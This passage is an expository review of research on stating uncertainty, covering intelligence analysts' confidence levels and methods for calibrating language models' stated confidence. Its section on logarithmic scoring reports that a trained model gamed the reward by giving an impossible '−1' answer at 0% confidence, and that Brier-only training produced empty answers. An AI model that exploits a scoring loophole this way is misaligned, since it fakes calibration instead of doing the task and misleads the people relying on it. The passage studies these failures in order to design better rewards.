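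If low confidence means that new information could easily change the estimate, "almost certainly" with low confidence is close to a contradiction. If "almost certainly" means 97%, the possible future estimates must average 97%, so the estimate can have at most a 6% chance of falling to 50% or below. (At 6%, the average reaches 97% only if every other outcome leads to complete certainty: 0.94 × 100% + 0.06 × 50% = 97%.) But if low confidence means that the judgement rests mostly on background knowledge, the combination makes sense. Hayden was in the same position as the doctor who rules out a rare disease without testing for it. A reader can't tell from the words "low confidence" which of the two meanings an analyst intends.

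### Can people use these distinctions?

In the first of two experiments, Friedman and Zeckhauser recruited 223 national security professionals at the National War College in Washington, mostly mid-career military officers. The participants read about a hostage rescue, a drone strike and a restriction on air travel after a reported terrorist plot. Each description gave one of two probabilities, 15 percentage points apart. For example, the chance that the hostages were in the compound was either 60% or 75%. The descriptions also varied in how much reliable evidence the analysts had, whether the analysts disagreed, and whether further investigation could substantially change their assessment.

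Participants used seven-point scales to rate whether decision-makers should approve the action, whether they should gather more information first, whether acting would be ethically problematic and whether it would be hard to defend in public. Probability and each of the three kinds of confidence had a statistically significant effect on at least two of these ratings. The effect of reliable evidence on approval just missed significance (p = 0.06). As expected, responsiveness had its largest effect on whether to gather more information first, twice as large as its effect on any other rating. Reliable evidence had its largest effect on how hard the action would be to defend in public.

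Friedman and Zeckhauser had expected disagreement to matter most for ethics and politics, but it too had its largest effect on the decision to wait and gather more information. The average ratings for that option are below.

| | Assessment could change | Assessment unlikely to change |
|---|---|---|
| Significant disagreement among analysts | 5.32 | 5.01 |
| Minimal disagreement | 5.19 | 4.31 |

When the assessment could change, most participants wanted to wait, whether or not the analysts disagreed. When it was unlikely to change, they were clearly more willing to act if the analysts agreed. Friedman and Zeckhauser think participants first asked whether waiting would bring new information and, if it wouldn't, whether the analysts agreed. Participants may instead have doubted that an assessment was final while the analysts still disagreed.

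The second experiment tested whether people without training can make these distinctions in their own forecasts. A thousand people recruited online each estimated probabilities for ten political questions, such as whether Hillary Clinton would win the 2016 election. (The paper dates the survey to June 2017, which must be an error if these were real forecasts.) For each estimate, they rated on five-point scales whether they could defend it with reliable information, whether reasonable people could give very different answers, and whether further study could change their estimate.

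They gave all three kinds of confidence the same rating only 17% of the time. In a quarter of cases, the ratings differed by at least three points. The differences also followed a pattern. On Clinton's chances, for example, people thought they had unusually good information and were unlikely to change their minds, but that reasonable people were unusually likely to disagree. On whether American forces would kill or capture al-Qaeda's leader, they said they had unusually little reliable information.

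So ordinary people can apply the three ideas consistently. The experiment does not show that their ratings were accurate, for example that the estimates they thought unlikely to change stayed the same. In both experiments, participants worked with plain sentences about evidence, disagreement and further study, so they did not have to work out what "moderate confidence" meant.

### "I am 90% sure" and "there is a 90% chance"

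In ordinary English, being confident of something usually means thinking it likely. In *Two Dimensions of Subjective Uncertainty*, Ülkümen, Fox and Malle (2016) studied a finer difference between two ways of stating the same probability. "I'm 75% sure the Amazon is longer than the Nile" sounds natural because the answer exists and the speaker just doesn't know it, which researchers call epistemic uncertainty. "I believe there is a 75% chance" sounds better for getting at least one head in two coin tosses, where the uncertainty is aleatory, meaning that the outcome is random. Many events involve both kinds. A basketball fan may say "I'm 75% sure" when thinking about how two teams match up, and "there's a 75% chance" when thinking about how often each team has won lately.

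The researchers compared sentences from two years of *New York Times* articles, some containing words such as "sure" and "confident" and others containing words such as "chance" and "likely". They also asked people which type of statement sounded more natural for various events. In both cases, people tended to use confidence statements for things someone could know and likelihood statements for things they saw as random.

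Readers also inferred different reasoning from the two kinds of statement about the same event. They took "I'm 90% sure" as a sign that the speaker had thought about this particular case and felt they knew the answer, and "there is a 90% chance" as a sign that the speaker knew how often such things happen. In two further studies, people completed sentences that began in one of the two ways or filled in the percentage themselves. The wording influenced which kind of uncertainty they thought about.

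Both phrases give a probability, so neither expresses analytic confidence. But the difference in wording could still mislead a reviewer. If a system writes "I am 95% sure that the change is safe", the reviewer may assume that it studied the code, even if the figure comes only from the record of similar changes. Everyday usage may also help explain why official confidence levels fail. Readers are used to "confident" describing how likely something is, so they will take "high confidence" to mean a higher likelihood.

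### Does a key help with confidence?

Printed ranges help people read probability words, so they might also help with confidence ratings. Duke (2023) tested this in *Probability and confidence*, using reports about three overseas military operations. Participants gave numerical estimates, including an interval, for the analysts' judgements and rated their support for approving or delaying each operation. The first experiment had 275 participants and the second had 796.

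Duke compared four formats. The first gave only the probability phrase and the confidence level in the text. The second added a standard key to the probability phrases. The third used a revised key in which each phrase's range depended on the confidence level, and the fourth printed such a range directly after the phrase. For example, "likely" might mean 55–80% at low confidence and 65–70% at high confidence (these numbers are invented). Mandel and Irwin had warned that readers may mistake the official range for the author's doubt about the particular case, but that reading would be correct in Duke's last two formats.

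The keys and printed ranges helped people understand the probability phrases but did not help with confidence. Even though the revised formats translated confidence into the width of a range, participants did not correctly adjust the width of their own intervals to the analysts' level of confidence, and their decisions about the operations did not properly reflect it either.

In the second and third experiments, Duke also tested the effect of telling participants where the analyst's uncertainty came from. In the third, with 510 participants, this information made their approval of the operations match the confidence level more closely. The result fits Friedman and Zeckhauser's first experiment, in which officials responded sensibly to plain statements about evidence, disagreement and further study. It is still only limited evidence that such explanations help, because the improvement was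 in approval, and being less willing to approve an operation at low confidence is clearly right only if there is time to learn more.

Naming the source of the uncertainty also gives a reviewer something to act on. If the reviewer of the log-file change reads only "Probably safe, moderate confidence", they have to guess what is missing. A system could instead write, "There is a 75% chance that the change is safe. I could not open the file that controls who may read the log, and reading it would take about ten minutes."

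## Training language models to state their confidence

The simplest way to get a probability from a language model is to ask it for one, such as the 75% in "There is a 75% chance that the change is safe". How well that number matches the model's accuracy depends on the model, the task, the wording of the request and the training.

### Asking a model how sure it is

Researchers usually ask a model to state its confidence as a percentage along with its answer. They can also show the model its finished answer afterwards and ask how likely it is to be correct. Instead of asking for a percentage, they can give the model a list of phrases to choose from, such as an official probability yardstick, or tell it to hedge in its own words when unsure. A hedge like "I believe it was 1987" doesn't state a probability, so someone has to estimate what probability readers would take it to mean.

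Two other methods estimate a model's confidence without using what it writes about its confidence. One uses the probabilities that the model gave to the words of its answer, but companies often keep these hidden. The other repeats the question and checks how often the answers agree. A version called semantic uncertainty groups the answers by meaning, so that "Paris" and "the French capital" count as the same answer. It may need ten answers to each question, which takes a lot of computation.

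*An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) compared several of these methods on two commercial models, DeepSeek Flash and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, using 99 general-knowledge questions. DeepSeek answered 91% of them correctly and Claude 92%. Having the model give a percentage with its answer worked well. The percentages differed from the observed accuracy by about 3 points on average for DeepSeek and 5 for Claude, and they separated right answers from wrong ones with AUROCs of 0.96 and 0.94. DeepSeek's Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.042. A model that is right 91% of the time and always says "91%" would score about 0.08 (0.91 × 0.09), so DeepSeek's percentages contained information about individual answers.

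The other methods gave different results for the same answers. When the researchers asked DeepSeek in a second step how confident it was in its finished answers, its average confidence was only 78%. Rewording that second request, for example by asking for the chance that the answer was wrong, moved between 4% and 9% of the answers across an 80% threshold. If a reviewer checked every answer below 80%, the wording of the request would therefore determine whether up to 9% of the answers were checked.

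Agreement between repeated answers was the weakest signal. Four of DeepSeek's nine mistakes and two of Claude's eight came up again in all three repetitions, because a model that has learned something false tends to repeat it. These figures are imprecise because there were so few mistakes. Errors in the answer key also make a well-founded "95%" look like overconfidence, and the automatic scoring had marked seven correct answers as wrong.

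### Harder questions

The same kind of stated confidence can be far off on difficult tasks. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (Tao, Yeh and colleagues, 2025) used SimpleQA, a set of short questions about obscure facts. GPT-5 mini, a smaller OpenAI model, answers only about 20% of them correctly. Each cell below shows the calibration error in percentage points, then the AUROC.

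| Model | Percentage | Hedges without instructions | Hedges on request |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 43, 0.72 | 47, 0.50 | 47, 0.53 |
| GPT-5 mini | 29, 0.81 | 48, 0.76 | 34, 0.81 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 49, 0.49 | 54, 0.62 | 20, 0.82 |
| Qwen3, 235 billion parameters | 46, 0.53 | 30, 0.51 | 19, 0.70 |

(Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and their count is the usual measure of its size.)

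GPT-5's ordinary wording did not help distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones, and asking it to hedge made little difference. Giving it more time to reason improved both its percentages and its hedges. Claude Sonnet 4's hedges, when requested, separated right answers from wrong ones much better than its percentages, which had an AUROC of 0.49, no better than guessing. No format was best for every model, so a team that wants to rely on stated confidence has to test the format as well as the model.

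Tao and colleagues scored the hedges with a small program trained on people's ratings of hedged sentences. Before training it, they discarded ratings far from the average of careful raters, keeping about 12,800 of 50,000. The program therefore estimates how a typical reader would interpret a hedge and leaves out most of the disagreement between readers that earlier surveys found.

Forecasting tasks can be harder still. In *GPU Forecasters*, Khan, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked models to predict the speed of GPU kernels, which are small programs for the graphics processors that run AI systems. For each kernel, the models divided 100% probability among eight bands of speed relative to a reference version, and the researchers treated the probability of the most likely band as the model's stated confidence. This confidence differed from the actual hit rate by 40 percentage points for DeepSeek-V4,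 48 for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B and 62 for Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Yet Gemini was the best of the four models at ranking the fastest kernels near the top.

Differences in question difficulty explain part of the contrast with the general-knowledge test. A model that states 95% confidence in every answer looks well calibrated on a test where it is right 95% of the time and badly overconfident on one where it is right 20% of the time.

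### Why ordinary training favours decisive answers

Reinforcement learning scores a model's answers and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. For mathematics and factual questions, developers usually give a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) points out that this encourages guessing. If a model has a 10% chance of guessing correctly, a guess has an expected reward of 0.1, while "I don't know" always gets 0. The reward also doesn't depend on stated confidence, so training doesn't correct a model that drifts towards saying "certainly" every time.

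Training on human preferences could have a similar effect if raters favour answers that sound sure. Damani and colleagues cite earlier studies in which reinforcement learning made even well-calibrated models overconfident.

In their own experiment, they used the 1-or-0 reward to train a small model, Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters, on questions from HotpotQA, which require facts from two paragraphs. The model's accuracy rose from 40% to 63%, and its calibration error fell from 53 to 37 points, but the error fell only because the model was right more often. Almost all its stated confidences were between 90% and 100%, and their AUROC was 0.50, no better than chance, so a reviewer could not have used them to choose which answers to check. On six other sets of questions, where accuracy hardly changed, the calibration error grew from 40 to 46 points.

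### A reward that includes the Brier score

Damani and colleagues' remedy is to make the model state a confidence and subtract a Brier score from the reward for correctness. If *c* is the stated confidence, the reward is

1 − (1 − c)² for a correct answer, and −c² for a wrong one.

A correct answer at 80% confidence earns 0.96, and a wrong one at 80% earns −0.64. The reward ignores the wording around the number.

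Suppose that an answer is correct with probability *p*. The expected reward is

p[1 − (1 − c)²] − (1 − p)c² = 2pc − c² = p² − (c − p)².

As with the Brier score alone, the expected reward is highest when the model states a confidence of *p*, the probability that its answer is correct. The expected reward is then *p*². Because *p*² grows with *p*, choosing the answer most likely to be correct also raises the expected reward.

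In the log-file example, suppose "safe" has an 80% chance of being right. Answering "safe" at 80% confidence gives an expected reward of 0.64, while claiming 100% lowers it to 0.60. Answering "not safe" at an accurate 20% gives only 0.04. A guess with a 10% chance of being right still has a small positive expected reward of 0.01 if the stated confidence is 10%. If the stated confidence is 100%, the same guess has an expected reward of −0.80.

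Both parts of the reward are necessary. If training used only the Brier score, a deliberately wrong answer at 0% confidence would get a perfect score. When Damani and colleagues tried this, the model's accuracy fell to zero, and it gave empty or trivial answers at 0% confidence.

### Why a logarithmic score can favour a wrong answer

The logarithmic score is another common way to grade probabilities, and like the Brier score it is best when the stated probability is the true one. It subtracts −ln *c* from the reward if the answer is correct and −ln(1 − c) if it is wrong. With the same reward of 1 for correctness and an accurate confidence, the expected reward is

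p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

| Chance that the answer is correct | Expected reward with Brier score | Expected reward with logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 10% | 0.01 | −0.23 |
| 30% | 0.09 | −0.31 |
| 50% | 0.25 | −0.19 |
| 80% | 0.64 | 0.30 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With the logarithmic score, a system that gives "safe" a 50% chance of being correct has an expected reward of −0.19 if it answers "safe" and states 50% confidence. It can get 0 by writing something that cannot be correct and stating 0% confidence. The nonsense answer has the higher expected reward whenever the best real answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right.

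The slopes of the two rewards explain the difference. As *p* rises, the Brier version of the expected reward changes at a rate of 2p, which is never negative. The logarithmic version changes at a rate of 1 + ln(p/(1 − p)), which is negative when *p* is below 27%. Raising the reward for correctness from 1 to 5 would lower that threshold to about 0.7%, but no finite reward would eliminate the threshold, because the logarithmic penalty has no upper limit.

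Damani and colleagues tested this with a guessing game. The 7-billion-parameter model saw up to five random draws from five possible outcomes and had to predict the next one. It could also answer "−1", which was never correct, and state a confidence of 0. After training with the logarithmic score, it answered "−1" almost every time, so its accuracy was zero and its calibration was perfect. After training with the Brier score, it kept making real predictions and was right 34.4% of the time, with a calibration error of 2 points.

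The collapse did not happen on HotpotQA, where the logarithmic version reached 59.5% accuracy and the Brier version reached 62.1%. The game explicitly offered an impossible answer and left the model very uncertain, which made the loophole easy to find. Damani and colleagues think the data and the size of the model both affect whether the model learns to exploit the loophole during training.

### What the calibration reward achieved

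For the main experiment, they removed one or both of the paragraphs needed to answer the question from two thirds of the HotpotQA training examples, so that the model would often have good reason to be unsure. They compared their method with ordinary correctness training, and with a second model trained to predict whether the first one's answers were right. The table also gives average results for six other sets of questions that none of the models had trained on.

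| Method (7 billion parameters) | HotpotQA accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC | Accuracy on other sets | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 39.7% | 53 points | 0.54 | 53.3% | 40 points | 0.54 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 37 points | 0.50 | 53.9% | 46 points | 0.50 |
| Correctness reward plus second model | 63.0% | 7 points | 0.66 | 53.9% | 24 points | 0.58 |
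| Correctness minus Brier score | 62.1% | 3 points | 0.69 | 56.2% | 21 points | 0.68 |

The combined reward nearly eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA. The 0.9-point difference in accuracy is too small to show that the reward made the model less accurate, because chance often produces a gap that size in a test of 1,000 questions.

The model also learned to write a short analysis of its uncertainty before giving a number, which more than doubled the length of its output. Most of the benefit came from the reward, not the analysis. Asking the correctness-trained model for the same analysis reduced its calibration error only from 37 to 34 points. When the model trained with the Brier term skipped the analysis, its error was only 9 points.

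Damani and colleagues also tried a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0.5 for "I don't know" and 0 for a wrong answer, which worked less well. Accuracy was again 62.1%, but the calibration error was 31 points. This reward trains a model only to judge whether its chance of being right is above or below 50%, so it doesn't train the model to distinguish a 60% chance from a 95% chance.

### New tasks and the cost in accuracy

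The average calibration error of 21 points on unfamiliar tasks is much better than 46 but still large. The error was 6 points on general-knowledge questions from the TriviaQA collection, but 34 on the obscure facts in SimpleQA, where the model was right only 12% of the time. When the model gave several incompatible answers to the same question, its confidences in them also often added up to more than 100%. So a system's good record on one kind of report does not show that its numbers will be right on another kind.

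In a second experiment, training on mathematics problems gave a calibration error on mathematics of 26 points with the correctness reward and 10 with the combined reward. On other subjects, the errors were 49 and 25 points. Damani and colleagues also tried showing the model 500 worked examples of uncertainty analysis first. This improved calibration further but lowered accuracy on other subjects from 50.9% to 43.8%. The model often found the right answer and then wrote an unrelated number in the answer field. Adding a line to the instructions telling it not to do this raised accuracy to 49.8%.

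They repeated the HotpotQA training on two more small models, OLMo-2 with 7 billion parameters and Qwen3 with 8 billion. Calibration error on HotpotQA fell from 38 to 9 points for OLMo-2 and from 36 to 23 for Qwen3. Across all four training runs without worked examples, adding the Brier term changed accuracy on HotpotQA or mathematics by less than one point. Accuracy on other tasks changed by between −1.6 and +2.3 points. Any loss of accuracy therefore looks small, but all these models have 8 billion parameters or fewer, and the results may not carry over to the strongest systems.

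A different reward may suit reviewers who only need to know which answers to check first. Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, rank the answers in each training batch by stated confidence. A correct answer earns more points the higher it ranks, and a wrong answer loses as many points as a correct one would earn at the same rank. In a large batch, a wrong answer at the 90th percentile of confidence loses about 2.3 points, compared with 0.7 for one in the middle. They report that their method separates right and wrong answers better than Damani and colleagues' reward. But the new reward depends only on the order of the confidences, so it does nothing to make them well calibrated.

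### A forecasting test with and without the Brier term

Khan and colleagues also tested calibration rewards on forecasts of kernel speed made by GPT-OSS-20B, a model with about 20 billion parameters. They sorted the forecasts by stated confidence and checked whether the average error fell as confidence rose. Their violation score is 0 if the error always falls and 1 if it always rises.

The untrained model scored 0.22. Training that rewarded only the correct speed band raised the score to 0.52, because the model became confident about some forecasts that were far off. When the researchers added a Brier term to the same reward, the score fell to 0.05, so more confident forecasts were almost always closer to the truth on average.

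The results for calibration error were less dramatic. It fell from 44 to 41 points even with the correctness reward alone, and to about 34 with the Brier term. The two measures can disagree because calibration error depends only on whether the forecast hit the right band, while the violation score also reflects how large the miss was. If a model says "twice as fast" with 90% confidence, a kernel that turns out 1.5 times as fast and one that turns out 6 times as fast each count as one miss in the calibration error.

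Training also raised the average forecast error by 0.10 to 0.13, from a starting value of 0.64 (in multiples of the reference speed), whichever reward the researchers used. The error rose by nearly as much without the Brier term, so that term cannot be the only cause. With the Brier term, the ranking of the fastest kernels seemed to improve by 2 points, which is less than the variation between repeated runs of the untrained model.

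### Teaching a model to hedge

Developers can also use supervised training on examples of suitably hedged answers. To train the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 this way, Tao and colleagues had it answer 200 SimpleQA questions ten times each and used semantic uncertainty to assign each question one of five confidence levels. Larger models wrote 40 answers to each question with hedges at the assigned level, and the researchers trained Qwen3 on the resulting 8,000 question-answer pairs. They tested its hedges on other SimpleQA questions and on NQ-Open, an easier set.

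| Qwen3's hedges | SimpleQA: calibration error, AUROC | NQ-Open: calibration error, AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Without instructions | 77.8 points, 0.48 | 44.0 points, 0.50 |
| On request | 71.5 points, 0.66 | 40.7 points, 0.57 |
| After training, without instructions | 75.5 points, 0.58 | 28.4 points, 0.73 |

Training helped on both SimpleQA and NQ-Open. It helped more on NQ-Open, although all the training questions came from SimpleQA. On SimpleQA, asking the untrained model to hedge worked better than training.

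The weak result on SimpleQA may be partly due to the choice of target. Semantic uncertainty measures how consistently a model answers, not how often it is right, and for this model on SimpleQA it was itself 49 points off. If a model gives the same wrong answer ten times, this training teaches it to sound sure of that answer. A calibration reward would penalise that confidence because it compares the model's confidence with whether its answer is correct.

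Supervised training can also improve answers without producing useful confidence estimates. Dhaliwal, Tadayon and colleagues (2026), in *From Critic to Confidence*, trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters to estimate the carbohydrates in meals and the prices of appliances. Supervised training gave the smallest errors, but the models' confidence was only weakly related to the size of those errors. Reinforcement learning with a reward that shrinks as the error grows gave much better confidence estimates. This method also trains a second model, called a critic, to predict the reward. Dhaliwal and colleagues kept the critic after training and used its prediction as the confidence estimate, so the first model never had to state its confidence.

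### Rewriting answers with a list of hedges

Hedges can also be corrected after the model has answered, without changing the model at all. Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, start by estimating the confidence of an answer from its wording, its word probabilities or the agreement between 20 repeated answers. They then adjust the estimate using questions whose correct answers they know. If *m* is the original estimate, the adjusted one has the log-odds

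w × ln(m/(1 − m)) + b,

where they choose *w* and *b* to fit the model's record. For example, if *w* is 0.5 and *b* is 0, an estimate of 90% (odds of 9 to 1) becomes 75% (odds of 3 to 1). The method then looks in a prepared list for hedges that readers would take to mean about 75%, and a language model rewrites the answer using them.

Yeh and colleagues tested the method on five models with between 7 and 31 billion parameters, using exam questions, reading comprehension and questions that invite common misconceptions. When the method started from agreement between repeated answers, rewriting reduced the calibration error of the wording by 45% to 59%. The reduction was still 30% to 62% when they fitted the adjustment on one set of questions and applied it to another. Rewriting doesn't put accuracy at risk in the same way as training, since it is meant to change only how sure the answer sounds.

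These gains are less certain than they look, because the "readers" were three language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The same models had scored the hedges for the list, so the method chose phrases to suit the models that later graded the result. Yeh and colleagues checked the models against Tao and colleagues' human ratings, but those ratings leave out much of the disagreement between people. Other tests also found that some small models interpret probability phrases very poorly. The method calculates an adjusted probability before it chooses a hedge, so a developer could print that number beside the answer instead.

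## Whether training separates confidence in an answer from certainty about a conclusion

A calibration reward trains confidence in the answer. A reviewer can read that confidence as the probability of a claim only if the answer simply asserts the claim. In the log-file example, suppose again that the system never received the rules on who may read the log, and that half of all changes with the same visible code turn out to be safe. Given what the system knows, this change has a 50% chance of being safe. The system could respond in three ways.

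| Response to "Is the change safe?" | What a grader can mark | How a reviewer could read it |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes", with 50% answer confidence | Whether "yes" was right, once someone has checked the change | 50% likely to be safe |
| "The chance is 50%", with 90% confidence in that estimate | The 50%, with a Brier score; the 90% only if the grader knows the true chance | 50% likely to be safe, or 90% |
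| "The evidence does not settle it", with 90% confidence that this is the right verdict | The verdict, if the answer key allows "undetermined" | Undecided, or 90% likely to be safe |

The number is especially easy to misread if a tool shows reviewers nothing else and puts it in a column headed "confidence". If a check takes one hour and repairing a leak would take four, a reviewer who reads the 90% as the chance of safety will skip the check, although it is worth doing when the chance of safety is 50%.

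### What the grader's mark can teach

Suppose training uses the reward for correctness minus a Brier score. The answer key then determines whether training encourages "Yes" at 50% confidence or "The evidence does not settle it" at 90%. If the key records only whether each change was safe, "Yes" has an expected reward of 0.25. The other response matches neither possible answer, so the grader marks it wrong and it gets −0.81. If the correct answer in the key is "undetermined", that response gets 0.99 and "Yes" gets −0.25.

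The 90% in "The chance is 50%, with 90% confidence" is harder to train. The fair coin and the untested coin each have a 50% chance of landing heads on the next toss, so if the score depends only on that toss, any given report has the same expected score for both coins. Such a score can't reward a model for being confident about the fair coin's 50% and unsure about the other's. Two tosses of the same coin would help, because the fair coin gives two matching results half the time and the untested coin two thirds of the time (if every bias is equally likely). But a code change either leaks or doesn't, so running it again would give the same outcome.

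*Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* (2022) found that formulas for scoring a system's uncertainty about a probability encourage it to report more or less confidence than it should have. *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2023) concludes more generally that there seems to be no formula that rewards honest reporting of this uncertainty in the way the Brier score rewards an honest probability.

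### An argument about definite answers

The following argument is reasoning, not an experimental finding.

1. A correctness reward with a Brier term trains the stated number to match the chance that the grader will mark the answer correct.
2. If every training question has a definite answer, such as "safe" or "Paris", that chance equals the chance that the claim in the answer is true.
3. A model that reports answer confidence and a model that reports the likelihood of the claim therefore give the same number in every example and earn the same reward. Training gives no reason to tell the two quantities apart.
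4. The quantities differ when the right answer is "undetermined" or a probability. What the trained model reports in such cases depends on something other than this reward.
5. Training examples with such answers would separate the quantities. If "undetermined" is right 90% of the time, a model that puts 90% beside it has an expected reward of 0.81, while a model that puts the claim's 50% there has only 0.65.

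The reward trains the number against the grader's mark. Damani and colleagues note that their problem statement does not distinguish uncertainty due to missing knowledge from uncertainty due to chance. But even a definite question allows more than one kind of confidence. *CALIBER* (2026) distinguishes the chance that a model will solve a question, estimated before it starts reasoning, from the chance that the answer it then gives is correct. A model might solve a question in six attempts out of ten and still be able to identify which attempts went wrong. *CALIBER* gives each estimate its own training target, which supports the last step of the argument, that training can separate two kinds of confidence if they differ in the examples and each gets its own mark.

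Some training sets include questions that the evidence can't settle, which complicates the claim that confidence in an answer and certainty about a conclusion agree in every example. Damani and colleagues, for instance, removed paragraphs from HotpotQA but still graded each answer by whether it exactly matched the original one. When the evidence was missing, the best response was therefore a guess with low stated confidence. This teaches a model to lower its confidence when evidence is missing, but not to state with high confidence that the passages don't contain the answer.

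*Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) trained models on questions about news events, such as who would become prime minister of Ukraine, and asked for a name and a probability. With a reward equivalent to the one above, the model answered "Unknown" with a confidence near zero in about 40% of samples. The near-zero figure is the chance that the word "Unknown" will match the name in the answer key, not the model's confidence that the answer is unknown.

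Answering "Unknown" with 0% confidence always earns nothing, and a guess with a 10% chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.01. When Chandak and colleagues added an extra point for each correct answer, the expected reward for that guess rose to 0.11, and "Unknown" fell to about 4% of samples. The change improved the forecasts, but it also taught the model to name somebody when a reviewer might have preferred to be told that there was little evidence.

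The weakest step in the argument is inferring what a model will do from the claim that training gives it no reason to tell confidence in an answer from certainty about a conclusion. Language models also learn from human writing, which contains plenty of sentences like "I'm certain that nobody knows", so a model may separate the two even if the reward never required it. Commercial models may also have trained on questions whose right answer is "it can't be determined". A calibration reward on definite questions therefore doesn't guarantee the separation, but we can't conclude from this argument that models lack it.

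Finally, examples with "undetermined" as the right answer are useful only if someone has established that the evidence is insufficient. That is easy to establish in a logic puzzle, but in a large program the rule that would settle the question may be in a file the grader overlooked.

### Training on forecasts

Forecasting seems a natural way to teach models about open questions, since nobody knows the outcome when the model answers. *FutureWorld* (2026) trains models on real upcoming events, and its reward is minus the squared difference between the probability the model gives an event and the outcome. This reward directly trains the 50% in "The chance is 50%". It doesn't train a second number for the model's confidence in that estimate, because the response doesn't include one.

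Training with scoring rules improves stated likelihoods. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) trained models with several scoring rules and compared them on 965 new questions. All of them had lower Brier scores and calibration errors than the original model, and the logarithmic score gave the lowest calibration error. The logarithmic score can't favour deliberately wrong answers here, because the model gives only the probability of an event, with no separate answer to get wrong.

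When the answer is a name, as in the work of Chandak and colleagues, the number expresses confidence in that answer instead. Their training questions all had definite answers too. A language model wrote about 745,000 candidate questions from news articles, and a second model rejected 60% of them, most often because the article did not clearly settle the answer. After training, calibration also improved on three standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, which also have definite answers. Forecasting can therefore train either confidence in an answer or certainty about a conclusion, depending on the question format, but neither format requires both in the same response.

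A grader needs a reference probability to mark "The chance is 50%" as right or wrong. Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025), in *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, took theirs from Metaculus, a forecasting website, using questions with at least 100 human forecasts each. They argue that comparing a forecast with the final outcome penalises justified uncertainty. That is true of a single question, but over many questions the Brier score still favours honest probabilities. A more important advantage of a reference is that a grader could count an estimate within, say, five points of it as correct, and so also train the 90%, the model's confidence in its estimate. The model would then learn how likely it is to agree with the crowd, which is a reasonable substitute for how likely it is to be right only where the crowd forecasts well.

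Yuan and colleagues used the human forecasts for testing, not training. Small models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters often moved their forecasts in the right direction after reading a relevant news item, but far too little.

### Confidence in "not enough evidence"

Automatic fact-checkers often have a verdict for claims that the evidence doesn't settle, so they could show how confidence in such a verdict works. But some deliberately merge confidence in the verdict with certainty about the claim. The system in *Trust but Verify* (2026) labels a claim "supported", "refuted" or "not enough information", gives the label a confidence score, and changes the label to "not enough information" if the score is below 0.6. Similarly, *R2VC* (2026) can change any verdict with a calibrated confidence below 0.60 to "uncertain".

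This is a sensible way to avoid rash verdicts, but a reviewer can no longer tell what the label means. The system may have found that the sources don't address the claim, in which case the reviewer should look for more sources. Or a source may settle the claim, but the system interpreted it poorly and gave "supported" a score of 0.55, in which case the reviewer should read that source.

A model can also report a confidence number that doesn't match how sure it is of its verdict. In *Rethinking LLM Verification* (2026), DeepSeek-R1 could answer "unknown" on a set of medical questions. It reported higher confidence for its correct answers than for its wrong answers or its "unknown" verdicts. The number beside "unknown" therefore seems to reflect how little the model knew about the claim rather than how sure it was that "unknown" was the right verdict. The low numbers would also make sense if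 the model expected graders to count "unknown" as wrong.

Li, Shung and Stadie (2026), in *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way*, trained a model's confidence to change with the evidence. For each question, they gave the model different parts of the evidence, measured how often it answered correctly from each part, and trained its pre-answer confidence to match that rate. Across medical diagnosis and questions that need several facts, this lowered the Brier score by up to 60%. The confidence also responded to which pieces of evidence were present, not just how many.

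This would help a reviewer decide whether to supply another file, but the target is still the chance of a correct definite answer. That chance is low if the access rules are missing, or if all the files are there but the code is too difficult for the model. Only in the first case should the model say that the evidence does not settle the question.

A model's stated confidence can be close to its accuracy without reflecting conflicts in the evidence. In an older experiment, reported in *From Evidence to Belief*, Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o 200 science questions. Without supporting text, its average stated confidence was 93% and it answered 73% correctly. With helpful text, the figures rose to 99% and 92%. When the researchers added sentences contradicting half of that text, the figures hardly changed, at 98% and 91%. The 98% was only a little too high as a measure of confidence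 in the answers, but a reviewer who took it to mean that the sources agreed would have been badly misled.

### Telling an unclear question from missing knowledge

"The evidence does not settle it" can also mean that the question has more than one reasonable reading. Nan, He and colleagues (2025), in *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?*, asked a model the same question ten times and used a second model to identify why the answers differed. When the question was who was prime minister of Canada in 1920, some answers named Robert Borden, who served until July, and others named Arthur Meighen, who took over from him. The answers differed because the question didn't specify which part of 1920, not because the model lacked the facts.

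The researchers tested these diagnoses by clarifying the questions and asking them again. The answers became much more consistent where the second model had attributed the uncertainty to an ambiguous question, but not much more consistent where it had attributed it to missing knowledge. So the pattern of answers contains information about the source of uncertainty that a single percentage leaves out. But this method needs ten answers and another model to interpret them, so it doesn't show that the first model could have given the reason itself.

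### Do the number, the wording and the internal signals agree?

If a model had one general sense of how settled a matter is, the confidence number it gives and the certainty of its wording should rise and fall together. Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026), in *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, tested this on Qwen3-4B, a small model, using logic puzzles. In one, a pencil is in the red, white or blue box but not the white one, and the model is asked whether it is in the blue box. The right response is that it might be. In 150 other puzzles, the clues ruled out all but one box.

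The 300 unsettled puzzles appeared in three formats. When the model completed a sentence about where the object was, it wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of cases. When it could answer "I don't know", it gave a definite answer in 27%. When it had to rate its confidence in the answer from 1 to 5, it chose 5 (certain) in 80%.

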